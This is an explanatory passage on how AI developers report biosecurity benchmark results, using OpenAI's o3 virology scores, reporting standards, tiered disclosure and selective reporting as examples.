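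Missing details can change a decision. In its report on o3, OpenAI gave the same score, 59%, for o3 and the older o1 on the Virology Capabilities Test. A developer whose rule was to add protections only after an improvement would have seen no reason to act. But OpenAI had used an easier format with one correct option. On the harder format that SecureBio recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*

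That comparison covered three of the most detailed developer reports from spring 2025. None included an example question, a full account of elicitation or specific conditions that would overturn its conclusions. The reporting standard it used also calls for developers to state how long they had to interpret the results before release and whether anyone notably disagreed with the interpretation. These details are easy to provide and would help outsiders see whether a test could have influenced the launch. McCaslin and colleagues stress that their standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer can meet it fully while reporting a bad test.

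Some details of these assessments are too dangerous to publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends publishing the research question, general methods, participants' backgrounds, main findings and limitations. Full threat models and detailed methods would go only to trusted experts, and specific weaknesses in a model would be disclosed only to those who can fix them, at least until they have done so.

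A company's disclosures may also depend on the result. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. This makes sense because a release may depend on that claim, and explaining it usually gives attackers less useful information. But if companies describe reassuring results in detail and worrying ones only briefly, the public record will make models look safer than they are.

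Two organisations can read the same complete report and make different decisions. NTI's working group plans to give its participants the same finding and ask what it would mean for safeguards, deployment and release. The exercise is meant to separate disagreements about the evidence from differences in organisations' threat models and thresholds. The group's planned reporting template would also include the decision that the result is meant to inform, so that a test designed for a chatbot's filters is less likely to be used to argue for releasing a model's weights openly.
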